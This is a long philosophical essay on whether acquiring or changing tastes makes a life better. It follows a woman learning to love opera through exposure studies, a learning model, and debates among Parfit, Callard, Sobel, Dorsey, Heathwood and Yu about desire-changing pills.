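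Cutting (2003) tested this with 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures, each pair by the same artist and similar in style and subject. To estimate how often people had seen each picture, he and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions in 980 books. When 166 undergraduates looked at the pairs, they preferred the more frequently reproduced picture 59% of the time, although they said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures. The rate was the same for students who had taken an art history course and those who had not. Sixty-three schoolchildren aged six to nine, who had seen much less art, chose the more reproduced picture only 51% of the time.

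These results alone are consistent with the view that the adults were responding to quality. Publishers may reproduce the better paintings more often, and young children may not yet be able to see what is good about them. But Cutting also changed students' exposure to the pictures over 21 lectures in a perception course. Students saw the less reproduced picture of each pair four times and the more reproduced one once, for about two seconds each time and without comment. Afterwards, 116 students chose the more reproduced pictures only 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the earlier class. A few seconds of exposure had erased the advantage of the better-known paintings. However, the classes were two years apart, and a choice between two pictures does not measure how much anyone enjoyed either.

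All of these pictures were by respected painters, so quality may have varied too little to matter. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment that included paintings they considered bad. They compared the Pre-Raphaelite John Everett Millais with Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whose work one critic called a kitsch crime against aesthetics. They divided more than 100 students at Leeds into two groups. One group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times during classes, while the control group saw none. Both groups then rated all the paintings. Exposure reduced liking for the Kinkades but not for the Millais paintings. The University of Leeds announced in *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* that liking for Millais rose, but in their own summary the researchers reported only that it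 did not fall.

They conclude that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value. But they compared only one bad painter, Kinkade, with one good one, Millais, so any other difference between the two painters' work could explain the result. Their plans for a follow-up are also a little worrying. They considered using Armen Eloyan, whose paintings critics had described in terms of badness, but dropped him because the paintings grew on them. If researchers exclude a supposedly bad painter because exposure makes people like his work, their experiment can no longer show that exposure makes people like bad paintings.

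Another possibility is that exposure strengthens whatever reaction a person starts with. *Mere Exposure Makes Negative Pictures Less Likeable* (Pestonji-Dixon and Graf, 2018), a conference poster, reports that 115 participants found unpleasant pictures more repulsive if they had already seen them without noticing. Disliking an opera is very different from being repelled by a photograph, but the result suggests that Clara should start with arias she half likes rather than repeatedly play ones she dislikes. When people listen closely to real music, their liking may also rise over the first few hearings and then decline with further repetition.

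### Opera, company and who gets the credit

Clara's evenings at the opera also include her colleague's company, and she has to work out how much of her enjoyment comes from each. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model this problem. Their model works like "learning by consuming", except that goods come in bundles, so she has to divide each surprise among the things she experienced together:

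new estimates = old estimates + ω × surprise

ω = Wx / (1 + x′Wx)

The surprise is the enjoyment she got minus the enjoyment she expected, and x lists how much of each good the evening contained. The matrix W records how uncertain she is about each good and how those uncertainties are connected. It is the inverse of a matrix that, in the simplest case, counts how often she has had each good and each pair of goods together.

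Suppose music and company are each really worth 1 to Clara. She has tried music alone once, on an off night, and got 0.8. She has tried company alone once, on a good night, and got 1.2. Three times she has had both together, and each time she got 2. Her best estimates are 0.8 for music and 1.2 for company, which fit all five evenings perfectly. What she learns next depends on what the next evening contains:

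| Next evening | She expects | She gets, on average | New estimate for music | New estimate for company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of music, 1 of company | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.800 | 1.200 |
| 1.2 of music, 1 of company | 2.16 | 2.20 | 0.808 | 1.202 |
| Music alone | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.873 | 1.145 |

If she repeats the usual evening, her two mistakes cancel out, so she gets what she expected. She could do this for years without finding out that she undervalues the music. If the opera runs a little longer, the evening goes better than expected, but she can't tell whether the music or the company made the difference. She raises both estimates, including the one for company, which was already too high. Only the evening of music alone moves both estimates towards the truth. The music turns out better than she thought, and since she knows that the two together are worth about 2, she infers that the company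 is worth less than she thought.

Della Lena and colleagues prove that a person's estimates converge on her true tastes only if her experiences keep varying in every direction, so that no combination of goods goes untested. On average, she learns fastest by trying each good by itself, equally often. Repeating the most familiar combination slows her learning, a result the researchers connect with recommender systems that favour popular items. Clara would therefore learn her tastes faster if she sometimes went to the opera alone and saw her colleague somewhere else.

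The model describes how an ideal statistician would learn, with no data on how people actually do. It also covers only the discovery of tastes a person already has. If the season gives Clara a new taste, the true value of music changes while she is estimating it, but the updating rule gives her first dull evenings as much weight as her latest ones. She could then keep underrating opera for some time after coming to love it.

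### A higher rating by which standard?

Suppose better experiments showed that training raises enjoyment ratings, even after allowing for trained people's stricter scoring and drier vocabulary. A hedonist who treats pleasure as a plain feeling would then only have to weigh the added pleasure against the burdens of training. On theories that give attitudes a larger role, the original puzzle would remain, because the training helped form the standard people use to rate their enjoyment.

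Cutting's lectures illustrate the difficulty. He shifted students' preferences towards less famous paintings by showing those paintings more often. If he had shown another class the famous ones more often, its preferences would presumably have shifted the other way. Each class would have favoured the paintings it had seen most, and neither preference would show that the other class was mistaken.

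If Meskin and colleagues are right, repeated looking helps people tell good paintings from bad, so the effect of exposure is not quite so arbitrary. Someone would then have a reason to trust her later opinion of Kinkade. This would help Clara less, because she is choosing between opera and dance music, and both may be good of their kind.

It also wouldn't settle how to describe the trained wine drinker. She may think she used to be too easily pleased by $10 wine, while her untrained self would have said the course made her fussy. Either view would be consistent with ratings of 2.23 before the course and 2.10 after.

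## How does a reason to change an outlook differ from a reason to act within it?

In her first winter of training, Clara goes to *Rigoletto* with a colleague. The colleague wants to hear the quartet in the last act, while Clara is there because loving opera would make her life richer.

Both have a good reason to be there, but neither could be there for the other's reason. Clara's reason does not make the quartet beautiful to her, and the colleague, who already loves opera, has not come to learn to love it. Different facts would also weaken each reason. If the soprano has lost her voice, the colleague might as well go home, but Clara could still use the practice. If Clara learns that she is about to move to a town with no opera house, she has much less reason to keep training, whereas the same news would make the colleague keener to hear tonight's performance. And if someone offered Clara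 a pill that would make her love opera by morning, she could take it and skip *Rigoletto* without losing anything she came for, but the pill would be useless to the colleague.

Kubala, in *Aesthetic Practices and Normativity*, similarly distinguishes reasons internal to an aesthetic practice from reasons external to it. Internal norms explain which actions and attitudes are correct within the practice, for instance that a pianist should play the notes in the score, but not why anyone should take up the piano.

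### The demon and the saucer of mud

Derek Parfit calls a reason to want something *object-given* if it comes from what the thing is like, and *state-given* if it comes from what wanting the thing would do for the person. The colleague has an object-given reason to want to hear the quartet because of the way it sets the flirting against the grief. Clara's thought in the foyer looks like a state-given reason to want opera for its own sake, since wanting it that way would benefit her.

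State-given reasons are a problem for a popular definition of value. On the *fitting-attitude analysis*, a thing is valuable if there are reasons to have a favourable attitude towards it, such as wanting it. Persson's *Primary and Secondary Reasons* discusses Roger Crisp's example of a demon who threatens you with severe pain unless you want a saucer of mud. If the threat is a reason to want the mud, then on this analysis the mud is valuable, which is absurd. The threat seems to be the *wrong kind of reason*. The difficulty is explaining why without appealing to the mud's lack of value, which would make the definition circular.

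Persson answers that the threat is a reason to want to want the mud, and to try to want it, but not really a reason to want it. Persson illustrates the difference with Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because believers may win eternal bliss. Nobody can come to believe just by thinking about the bliss. As Pascal noticed, all a person can do is attend mass and act like a believer. But someone who thinks that nature shows clear signs of design could go straight from that thought to believing in God.

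Persson therefore calls a fact a *primary* reason for an attitude only if a person could respond to the fact directly with that attitude, because she thinks the fact justifies the attitude. Eternal bliss is a *secondary* reason for belief, since it directly justifies only a desire to believe. Similarly, the demon's threat directly justifies only a desire to want mud.

The difference is clearer if the demon demands that you want mud at a later time, say Friday of next week. You have no reason to want mud today, but you now have a reason to want to be in the state of wanting mud on Friday. Persson doubts that "a reason now to want mud on Friday" can mean anything more than this.

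### Can Clara have a reason to love opera?

The point about timing fits Clara's case. She accepts her colleague's offer in October, and if she comes to love opera, it will be in her second winter. In October, the prospect of a richer life gives her a reason to want to love opera and to borrow some recordings, but no reason to want to hear *Rigoletto* for its own sake that week. She certainly can't respond to that prospect by enjoying the recordings.

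A defender of state-given reasons could reply that Clara has the reason even though she can't respond to it, just as an insomniac has an excellent reason to be asleep but can't fall asleep for that reason. Unlike sleep, though, wanting is an attitude that people hold for reasons. If we asked the colleague what makes the quartet worth hearing, "it's good for me to want to hear it" would not answer the question.

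Persson's reply seems correct, but it doesn't deprive Clara of a reason. If the benefit is a reason for her to want to be an opera lover, it is an ordinary object-given reason whose object is a life with opera in it. In *Taking Prudence Seriously*, Fletcher argues that facts about a person's well-being give her reasons of this sort. Fletcher imagines a choice between two outcomes for two strangers, Vikram and Julia. In one, Vikram gets 500 units of well-being and Julia gets 1, and in the other the numbers are reversed. The totals are the same, but Julia would be making a mistake if she didn't care which outcome she got. Even if well-being gave her no reasons for action, it would still give her a reason to prefer the outcome in which she does better.

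The demon example is also an imperfect model for the opera case, because the pain the demon threatens has nothing to do with what mud is like. He could have chosen sawdust instead. Clara's benefit would come from listening to the music, so on many theories of well-being it depends on what the music is like. On those theories, the features that draw her colleague to the quartet help explain why loving it would be good for her.

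Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, defends a theory that makes this connection even closer. If an aim is worth achieving, we have a reason both to have it and to try to achieve it, even if we lack the desire. If hearing the quartet is such an aim, Clara already has an object-given reason to want to hear it, and training would help her respond to that reason. But it is not obvious that anyone has a reason to listen to music that does not move her, apart from what she might learn from it.

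### When liking supplies the reason

For some choices, a person's liking seems to matter more than anything about the object. *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons* (Sobel, 2019) starts with cases such as a woman who loves Lagavulin whisky and a man who is more in the mood for jazz than classical music. Sobel's "Modest Claim" is that in such matters of mere taste, a person's favouring an option can give her a reason to choose it, even though nothing about the option requires her to favour it, at least if she knows what the options are like.

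Many philosophers deny even this. Michael Smith objects that a person's desires are arbitrary, because she might have started with quite different ones, and that arbitrary facts tend to lack the authority to give reasons. Sobel replies that this worry makes sense only where we are already confident that there is a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Torturing babies for fun would be wrong even if God liked it, so what God likes can't settle the matter. We have no such confidence about ice cream, and a friend who asks which dessert to bring wouldn't object that our preference for salted caramel is arbitrary.

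Sobel also points out that Parfit thought *likings* give us reasons but desires never do, and that we have no reasons for liking or disliking the sensations we do. It is hard to see why a liking we have for no reason should give us reasons if a desire we have for no reason does not.

Heathwood tries to keep the reasons without giving desires that authority. On his view, pleasure and welfare provide reasons, and both consist partly in facts about what a person desires, but the desires themselves never provide reasons in the relevant way. Sobel thinks this kind of view largely restates the Modest Claim. He argues that if every sensation a person likes is valuable in these cases, and no sensation she dislikes is, then surely the liking explains the value. Sobel seems right about that, but the dispute makes little difference to Clara. She neither likes the quartet nor gets pleasure from it, so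 on either view it gives her no reason of taste to be in the theatre tonight.

The Modest Claim leaves room for other sources of value. In *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, Kirwin says that many accept a hybrid view, on which some value comes from a person's own attitudes and some does not. Sobel's clearest cases of mere taste involve simple colours, sounds and flavours, but Sobel doesn't try to define exactly where mere taste ends. A preference for Verdi over Puccini is probably a mere taste, but it is much less clear whether a lifelong indifference to all music is one.

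Sobel also rejects Mill's view that we should defer to the majority of competent judges. Someone who knows whiskies as well as the other judges but prefers a different one has no reason to drink what the majority likes. If Clara gets through thirty operas, learns to hear everything her colleague hears and still prefers the dance band, she need not defer to the opera lovers.

None of this determines which likings Clara should have. Her love of dancing gives her a reason to go dancing on Friday, but it doesn't follow that she has a reason to keep loving dancing, any more than liking vanilla is a reason to keep liking it. Sobel stresses that a liking can give a person reasons even if she doesn't also like having it, so she could have good reasons of taste every evening without ever considering whether her tastes were worth keeping.

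### Satisfied desires and satisfied people

In *Desire's Own Reasons*, Tooming (2022) looks for a standard that applies to desires because of what desires are. The proposal distinguishes satisfying a desire from satisfying the person who has it, since you can get the ice cream you wanted and still be disappointed. Tooming suggests that a desire meets its own standard when getting the thing would also satisfy the person. A fact is one of "desire's own reasons" for wanting something if it explains why the thing would be satisfying. In Tooming's example, the fact that a mushroom soup is warm and has dill in it is such a reason if those qualities are what would make eating it satisfying.

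Satisfaction in this sense differs from pleasure. Someone can be satisfied because she is merely relieved, and direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres might be pleasant without being satisfying. Tooming describes the effects of satisfaction without analysing the concept. After getting something we wanted, we tend to want it less if it disappoints us and more if it lives up to our expectations. Imagination can have a similar effect. Tooming cites experiments in which vividly imagining food changed how much people craved it, and others in which imagining helping someone made people more willing to help.

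Tooming adds two requirements. Desire's own reasons must be able to change our desires directly, and a person aware of them must be able to see why they make the desire fitting. Tooming considers using second-order desires as the standard instead, so that Clara's desire to hear opera would be a good one if she wanted to have it. But then we would need a standard for the second-order desire, another for the desire that endorsed it, and so on. Our desires also grow and fade largely regardless of which ones we want to have.

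On this account, "loving opera would enrich my life" is a prudential reason for wanting to hear *Rigoletto*. Tooming separates prudential reasons from the reasons specific to desire, and allows that the prudential ones may be weightier. The colleague has reasons of the kind specific to desire, because features of the quartet explain why hearing it satisfies someone with the colleague's ear. Clara is training partly to become someone who would find it satisfying because of those same features.

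The account also helps with Parfit's example of the addictive drug. The addict's desire is satisfied daily, but if the dose never satisfies the addict, the desire fails by its own standard. A taste for opera can meet that standard. But so could a desire to stare at a wall, if a pill made someone find it deeply satisfying. Tooming accepts that people can have reasons of this kind even for reprehensible desires, and suggests only that lasting satisfaction may be better than satisfaction that fades quickly. So the standard can show that a new taste satisfies the person who has it, but not that acquiring it was an improvement.

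### Callard's music student

Clara is bored by the quartet at the opera, but she keeps trying to hear what her colleague hears in it. She isn't there because she enjoys the music, and she isn't just waiting for a future benefit either. The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks that people in this position act on a special kind of reason.

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. Someone who values opera believes it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and feels that these responses are warranted. Callard's mother values opera, so an expensive trip to Bayreuth would make sense for her. Callard only believes that opera is valuable, and people who know her would be mystified if she went. She couldn't come to value opera just by deciding that she ought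 to. As Callard argues in *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), someone who decides that she ought to have a value has learned that she is not as she ought to be, but she still doesn't have the value.

People sometimes change themselves to serve values they already have, which Callard calls *self-cultivation*. On a visit to relatives in Hungary, she gave up vegetarianism to be a good guest, and she tried to enjoy the meat as well as eat it. When she began a doctorate in Classics, by contrast, she saw something good in a classicist's life but could say only vaguely what she hoped to gain. She calls her effort to care about the texts for their own sake *aspiration*.

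Her main example involves two students in a music class, whom Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would happily get it without learning to appreciate music. Jane wants one too, but she would reject any way of getting it that didn't help her appreciate music. She can't say, to her own satisfaction, what she expects to get out of the class. She doesn't yet love music, so she promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer, or imagines walking into a concert hall as a music lover.

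If Jane said she was listening to the symphony because music is intrinsically valuable, she would be pretending to a love she doesn't have. If she mentioned only the grade, she would sound like Brad. Callard thinks that adding the two reasons together would describe a music lover who is, strangely, taking a music appreciation class. So Callard gives Jane a single *proleptic* reason with two faces. The "proximate" face reflects what appeals to her now, such as the grade or the chocolate. The "distal" face reflects the value of music, which she will grasp properly only once she has become the person she is trying to be. Thomason, in *Aspiration*, quotes Callard's view that a person can act rationally even if she knows that her conception of the good she is pursuing is not quite right.

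Katsafanas doubts that we need a new kind of reason. He once detested running but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge, so he tried to make himself enjoy it. The running became easier, and he began to notice things he liked about it, such as a sense of control over his own fatigue. In the end he loved it for its own sake. He had sufficient ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and they changed as he went along. Reasons also commonly combine without simply adding up. An athlete who wants both to win and to be challenged looks for opponents who are hard but not impossible to beat. Katsafanas also points out that people seldom understand their goals completely. Jane can say that music seems valuable to her and that people she respects value it, and that is already an intelligible reason to listen.

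Curiosity could also motivate Clara to sit through quite a few dull evenings. She sees her colleague leave the theatre in tears and wonders what she is missing. She wants to know what the quartet is like for someone who loves it, and she can't learn that from the programme notes.

A second-order desire to love opera could do the same. In one version of this idea, L. A. Paul suggests that choosing an experience that transforms what a person cares about may be rational for someone who prefers to have new preferences. Callard objects that this preference would be just as good a reason to emigrate as to have a child. But Clara wants to love opera in particular, because of what it seems to do for her colleague.

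Callard expects critics to say that a learner's weak early appreciation is enough to explain her progress. Callard replies that this appreciation supports the learner only as a swamp supports someone standing in its mud. She admits that a stubborn critic will want more than a metaphor, so she offers liberal education as her best example. Students go to college partly to find out what is worth wanting, whereas an ideal shopper knows what she wants before she enters the store.

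That is a good description of college, but a critic can accept it and still explain each student's choices by curiosity, trust in teachers and half-formed interests. Katsafanas seems right that we can explain why Clara takes her seat without proleptic reasons, but Callard's account is more useful for describing how she responds to boredom. According to the abstract of *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), the proleptic reasoner is aware of a defect in her appreciation and feels the need to improve. Clara fits this description because, when the quartet bores her, she suspects her own listening before she blames Verdi.

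This attitude is sensible for a beginner but risky to keep, because if Clara always blames her own ear, she could never conclude from any number of dull evenings that opera isn't for her. Callard's 2017 essay doesn't help her decide when to stop, because it assumes that the changes it discusses are for the better.

### Tastes that pay, and choices that were sound

Suppose Clara goes to the opera only to meet clients who hold season tickets. She meets them during the interval and has a contract by spring. If Tooming is right about how desires grow, these evenings strengthen her desire to meet clients. They don't strengthen her desire to hear the quartet, which disappoints her every time, so she stops going when the clients give up their seats.

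A taste that someone adopts only for its benefits may therefore fail to develop. Payment can still be useful at the start, as in the first of Chapman and Gneezy's two phases, and Brad may fall in love with a symphony that he meant only to pass an exam on. But the grade can only get him to listen, and then something in the music has to satisfy him. Persson makes a similar point about Pascal's reader, who wants to believe in God and so looks for evidence. Someone facing the demon would do well to look for something to like about mud, perhaps how cool it feels on a hot day. Clara's wish for a richer life can get her to the theatre, but once the performance starts she would do better to forget that wish and listen to the girl outside the inn.

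The distinction also means that an outlook can be worth leaving even if every choice made within it was sound. For years Clara chose the dance band over the opera every Friday. Given what she liked, she was right each time, because an evening of dancing was worth more to her than an evening of boredom. Yet in the table of 50 evenings a year, 20 years of such choices added up to far less than successful training with plenty of fine concerts, and no single Friday offered her a choice between those totals.

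The reasons she had on those Fridays came from her outlook, but they aren't reasons to have that outlook. Persson gives the example of someone with a strong desire to show off his courage by doing risky things. The fact that an act is risky gives him a reason to do it, but no reason to want to have such a desire, and it may well be a reason to want to be rid of it. Fletcher describes a child, Emily, who wants only to watch cartoons and eat ice cream. She might choose between cartoons with perfect judgement. School would satisfy none of her desires, but her life would go much better if she went, and Fletcher finds it plausible that this gives her a reason to go. Someone who thinks all reasons for action come from a person's present desires has to deny that she has this reason.

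Clara has no need to regret the dancing, though. Having a reason to change her outlook doesn't mean that she chose badly while she had it. Her colleague could have the opposite problem. An opera lover who keeps buying cheap seats behind a pillar has good reason to choose differently next time, but no reason to give up opera.

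## Is wanting what you already have as good as getting what you want?

Learning to love opera takes a year or more and may fail. If satisfied desires are what matter, it may be easier to improve a life by acquiring tastes that take little to satisfy, or by coming to want what one already has. In *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006), the philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a pill that changes desires instantly and at no cost. Arneson cares about a spouse, particular friends and relatives, philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove those desires and leave only a desire for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These are easy to get, so Arneson would satisfy more desires over a lifetime by taking the pill.

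Desire satisfactionism seems to imply that people should take the pill. If satisfaction is all that makes one desire better to have than another, people should form whatever desires are easiest to satisfy. Arneson counts this against desire theories. John Rawls similarly complained that anyone who accepted such a theory would be a "bare person", ready to drop any attachment or loyalty when they expected more satisfaction overall from doing so.

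However, the pill in Arneson's example both provides more satisfaction and replaces a marriage with television. To find out whether changing one's desires is as good as satisfying them, we need a case where the amount of satisfaction is the same either way.

### The pilot and the pill

Dorsey (2018), in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, discusses such a case. Faith is a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and has the skill and training for it. She can either take the last set of tests and become one, or take a pill that will permanently make her prefer to be a highly regarded pilot who stays on Earth. For simplicity, Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, assumes that Faith has no desire to be a pilot now, that the pill would completely remove her desire to be an astronaut, and that the new desire would be exactly as strong as the old one.

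Dorsey expects us to agree that taking the pill would be a mistake and that Faith ought to become an astronaut for her own sake. But she would want what she has equally strongly for the rest of her life either way, so a theory that counts satisfied desires seems to imply that the options are equally good for her.

Two easy explanations don't help. Dorsey stipulates that this pill works, so we can't appeal to the difficulty and risk of trying to change what we want in real life. We also can't appeal to the idea that only the preferences Faith would have if she were fully informed and rational count, because we can imagine that the pill changes those too.

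### Scoreism and Goodsism

Dorsey's solution, developed further in *A Theory of Prudence* (2021), is to keep a subjective theory of well-being and change the theory of reasons. Dorsey argues against *Scoreism*, the view that prudential reasons track a person's total welfare. In Heathwood's (2024) statement of the view, in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, a person's "welfare score" in an outcome is how well off she is in it overall. She has a prudential reason to do something if her score in the outcome would be positive, and the higher the score, the stronger the reason. On this view, if Faith would score 100 as an astronaut and 100 as a contented pilot, she has equally strong reasons for both.

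Dorsey accepts that Faith would be equally well off either way, but denies that this settles what she has reason to do. On the alternative, *Goodsism*, prudential reasons come from the particular things that are good for a person, not from her total well-being. Her *prudential ordering* ranks these things by how much they would benefit her at a given time. A hedonist would rank pleasures by size, and the person's list would stay the same all her life. A desire satisfactionist would rank the things she desires by how strongly she desires them, so her list would change with her desires. Faith's ordering includes being an astronaut but not being a pilot.

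Being a pilot would be on her ordering after the pill, though, and would stay there for the rest of her life. Dorsey thinks that past and future orderings matter as much as present ones, and so can't ignore this on the ground that only present desires count. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that a fact that would be a reason only if the person did the act can't count in favour of doing it. Being a pilot would be good for Faith only if she took the pill, so on this premise it can't be a reason to take the pill.

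Heathwood turns this into a test, which Eden Lin had proposed in a similar form. An outcome of an act supports the act only if it is on one of the person's past, present or future orderings *whether or not* she does the act. Becoming an astronaut passes because Faith already wants it, but being a pilot fails because it would be on her orderings only if she took the pill. Without the test, Faith's choice would justify itself. If she took the pill, being a pilot would be on all her later orderings, and she would have had most reason to take it. If she didn't take it, she would have had no reason to.

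The premise has some appeal even apart from this case. Getting what you want seems different from adjusting what you want until you have it. The pill doesn't bring Faith anything she regards as good, but only changes what counts as good for her. The political philosopher Brian Barry similarly distinguished in 1989 between favouring satisfying the desires people have and favouring creating satisfied desires.

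Dorsey calls taking the pill "aprudent", meaning that no prudential reasons count for or against it. Passing up the chance to become an astronaut would be imprudent, but that is a separate act. If Faith had already failed the tests and could never take them again, she would lose nothing by taking the pill, and it would spare her a lifetime of wanting to be somewhere else. It is hard to believe that she would have no self-interested reason to take it.

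Yu gives three such cases. Someone who likes Japanese food and has never tried Burmese food would want Burmese food much more if she tried it. Someone with no musical talent wants to be a violinist and would be miserable as one, but would be happy as an engineer if he could come to want that. A man strongly wants to be taller than he is. The diner may only be discovering a taste she already has, in which case Burmese food satisfies her existing preferences and Dorsey can recommend it. The man who wants to be taller is a harder case for Dorsey. His desire will stay frustrated whatever he does, so he seems to have a reason to lose it. Dorsey could reply that the man also wants not to be unhappy about his height, and that this existing desire gives him the reason. That seems right, but it makes the reason depend on his distress. If his height bothered him only a little, he would have almost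 no reason to stop wanting to be taller, however strong the desire was.

### Thinking a little longer

According to Heathwood, Faith has just as much reason to take the pill as to become an astronaut. Heathwood also argues that even if we share Dorsey's reaction to her case, it doesn't favour Goodsism, because a Scoreist can reach the same verdict by adopting another theory of welfare. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick described a view on which a person's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of everything he could do. Suppose Faith, imagining both futures in this way, wants the astronaut's life with a strength of 8 and the contented pilot's life with a strength of 5. If those numbers are also her welfare scores, she would be better off as an astronaut, and prudence would still favour the life with more well-being.

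Conversely, a theory can base reasons on goods and still treat the options as equal. On what Heathwood calls the Standard View, a person has a reason to do whatever would bring about something good for her, and the reason is as strong as the thing is good. This view avoids Dorsey's complaint that a welfare score is just a number with no value in itself. But being a pilot would be good for Faith once she had taken the pill, so the Standard View gives her a reason to take it. Excluding the pill takes the ban on reasons that depend on the act, and that ban needs its own defence.

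Heathwood's next case challenges the ban. Faith prefers to become an astronaut, but if she thought about it a little longer, she would come to prefer remaining a pilot, choose that, and go on preferring it. The structure is the same as before, with reflection in place of the pill. Being a pilot would be good for her only if she did the extra thinking, so by Dorsey's premise that good can't count in favour of thinking longer. Faith would therefore be making a mistake if she didn't sign up for the tests at once. That seems false, and people usually regard taking time over a big decision as prudent.

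A defender of the premise might say that the extra thinking would show Faith what she had valued all along. Heathwood blocks this reply by stipulating that she already has all the relevant information and can imagine both lives fully. If she kept thinking, a pilot's life would simply start to appeal to her. This stipulation also makes the extra thinking seem more like waiting for a mood to change than like deliberation, so we can't credit it with the usual advantages of reflection. But the objection doesn't need those advantages, because it requires only that Faith has no *stronger* reason to stop thinking now.

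Heathwood suspects that three features of the original case bias us against the pill. Most of us dislike the idea of drugs that settle major life choices. Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for a long time, and some philosophers, including Dorsey, believe we have reason to satisfy past desires. Being an astronaut also seems objectively the greater achievement, which should not matter on a purely subjective theory.

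To remove all three, Heathwood describes a man called Riesen who is painting his new house. Local rules allow only white and grey. The paints cost the same and last equally long, and he has never had a view about house colours. He imagines both vividly and finds that he prefers white, but he would come to prefer grey if he thought about it for longer. Whichever he picks, he will be glad of it and prefer it for ever. The extra thinking isn't stressful and doesn't keep him from anything else. By Dorsey's premise, Riesen should pick white now, but it seems obvious that it doesn't matter what he does.

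Faith cares whether she keeps her ambition, and this rightly influenced our view of her case. Riesen's liking for white, however, could easily be a whim, a preference that a person doesn't mind either satisfying or losing. Dorsey doubts that whims represent a person's values in the way that a good theory of well-being requires. The same doubt applies to Yu's example of a small child who could either have the chocolate ice cream she wants or swap that desire for an equally strong one for vanilla and get that.

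### Two drugs in Fargo

Heathwood's last case doesn't depend on a trivial preference in the same way. Steven has major depression, and either of two drugs would cure him fully and permanently. As a side effect, Drug C makes people prefer cold weather to warm, and Drug W does the opposite. Steven lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold, and will stay there for the rest of his life. He doesn't care now about the weather, or even about whether he will later live in weather he then prefers.

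Steven should clearly take Drug C. But he will prefer cold weather only if he takes it, so the premise seems to rule out the fact that he will live in a cold place as a reason to take it. Unlike Faith, he also has no present ambition that could outweigh the benefit.

Dorsey answered in the same issue, in *Response to Heathwood and Bradley* (2024). The 2018 article already contains some material for a defence. It mentions that in some cases there may be no fact, independent of a person's choice, about what her future ordering will be, and that her prudential obligations would then be indeterminate. This doesn't help with Steven, because it is determinate which drug he should take.

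Two other remarks in Dorsey's article are more useful. First, welfare scores could provide reasons after all, though perhaps very weak ones. A very weak reason would be enough to choose between the drugs, since everything else is equal. Second, a person can prefer a combination of a preference and its object, and that combination is then good for her because she prefers it. Once he has recovered, Steven will presumably want to live in weather he likes, whichever drug he took, and only Drug C will satisfy that desire.

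Both replies make it harder to deny that Faith has a prudential reason to take her pill. If scores provide even weak reasons, then she has some reason to take it. And if Steven's general desire for weather he likes can count in favour of Drug C, then a general desire for a job she loves can count in favour of Faith's pill. Dorsey could still say that Faith's specific desire to be an astronaut outweighs these reasons, but then prudential reasons would apply to her choice and weigh against the pill overall.

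The Sidgwickian theory works better for Faith's case than for Steven's. On this theory, a future is only as good for Steven as his present desire for it, and depression has left him with no desire about the weather. Drug C therefore gains him nothing unless fully imagining a life in the wrong climate would make him care. Heathwood offers the theory only to show that a Scoreist can agree with Dorsey about Faith, and he doesn't rely on it here.

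### Faith's other desires

The common reaction to Faith may be correct, but for a reason unrelated to her desires about jobs. Yu argues that when we imagine her, we give her desires that most of us have and that Dorsey's description leaves out. She probably wants to keep the desires that make her who she is, as a lifelong Red Sox fan wants to go on caring about the team. She probably doesn't want anyone or anything to change her psychology artificially. And she probably wants a meaningful life, which, on the account Yu favours, means setting goals, working towards them and achieving them.

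One such hidden desire is enough to make the options unequal. Yu supposes that Faith's desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5 and her desire to keep that desire has a strength of 3. The new desire to be a pilot would also have a strength of 5. Since a frustrated desire counts against a life, the sums come out like this:

| What the pill gives her | Astronaut | Pill |
|---|---|---|
| Only the desire to be a pilot | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
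| Also a desire of strength 3 to have lost the old ambition | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 |
| Also a desire of strength 6 to have lost the old ambition | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 + 6 = 8 |

The middle row addresses the objection that the pill could give Faith a "counter-desire" for every hidden desire it frustrates. Becoming an astronaut is still better, because it satisfies the hidden desire as well as the ambition. The bottom row is a tie, which Yu accepts. If it still seems that Faith ought to become an astronaut, the reason may not be prudential. It may instead be the reason a self-respecting person has to take her own commitments seriously.

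Heathwood treats the dislike of mind-altering pills as a distortion, while Yu treats it as a fact about what would be good for Faith. Both can be right, because taking a pill frustrates one of Faith's desires if she does dislike such pills, but we misjudge her case if we merely project our own dislike onto her. Both also conclude that if Faith had no such desires, she could reasonably choose either option.

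Clara's case fares well under Yu's approach. Yu observes that most people wouldn't worry if they came to appreciate classical music by spending time with friends who play it, but would worry if a drug had caused the change. Spending a season at the opera with a colleague is one of the least threatening ways to change a taste, and if Clara still loves dancing afterward, the change needn't frustrate any desire to remain who she is. The approach is weakest on the bottom row of the table, because a stronger pill could also change the hidden desires that count against taking a weaker one.

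### The desire machine

Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, imagines the strongest version. The title refers to Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, which gives people any experiences they want while cutting them off from the real world. Most people think that plugging in would be bad for them. Desire satisfactionists can explain why more easily than hedonists can, because people want to do things and have friends, and in the machine they would only seem to.

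Forrester's machine performs minor neurosurgery on a person, who then returns to the real world and desires everything that happens. Nothing frustrates her, and all her experiences are positive. She also loses all motivation to act or change things, and sinks into lethargy. Because her desires really are satisfied, desire satisfactionists can't object that she is living in a fake world. Their theory seems to imply that she should enter the machine.

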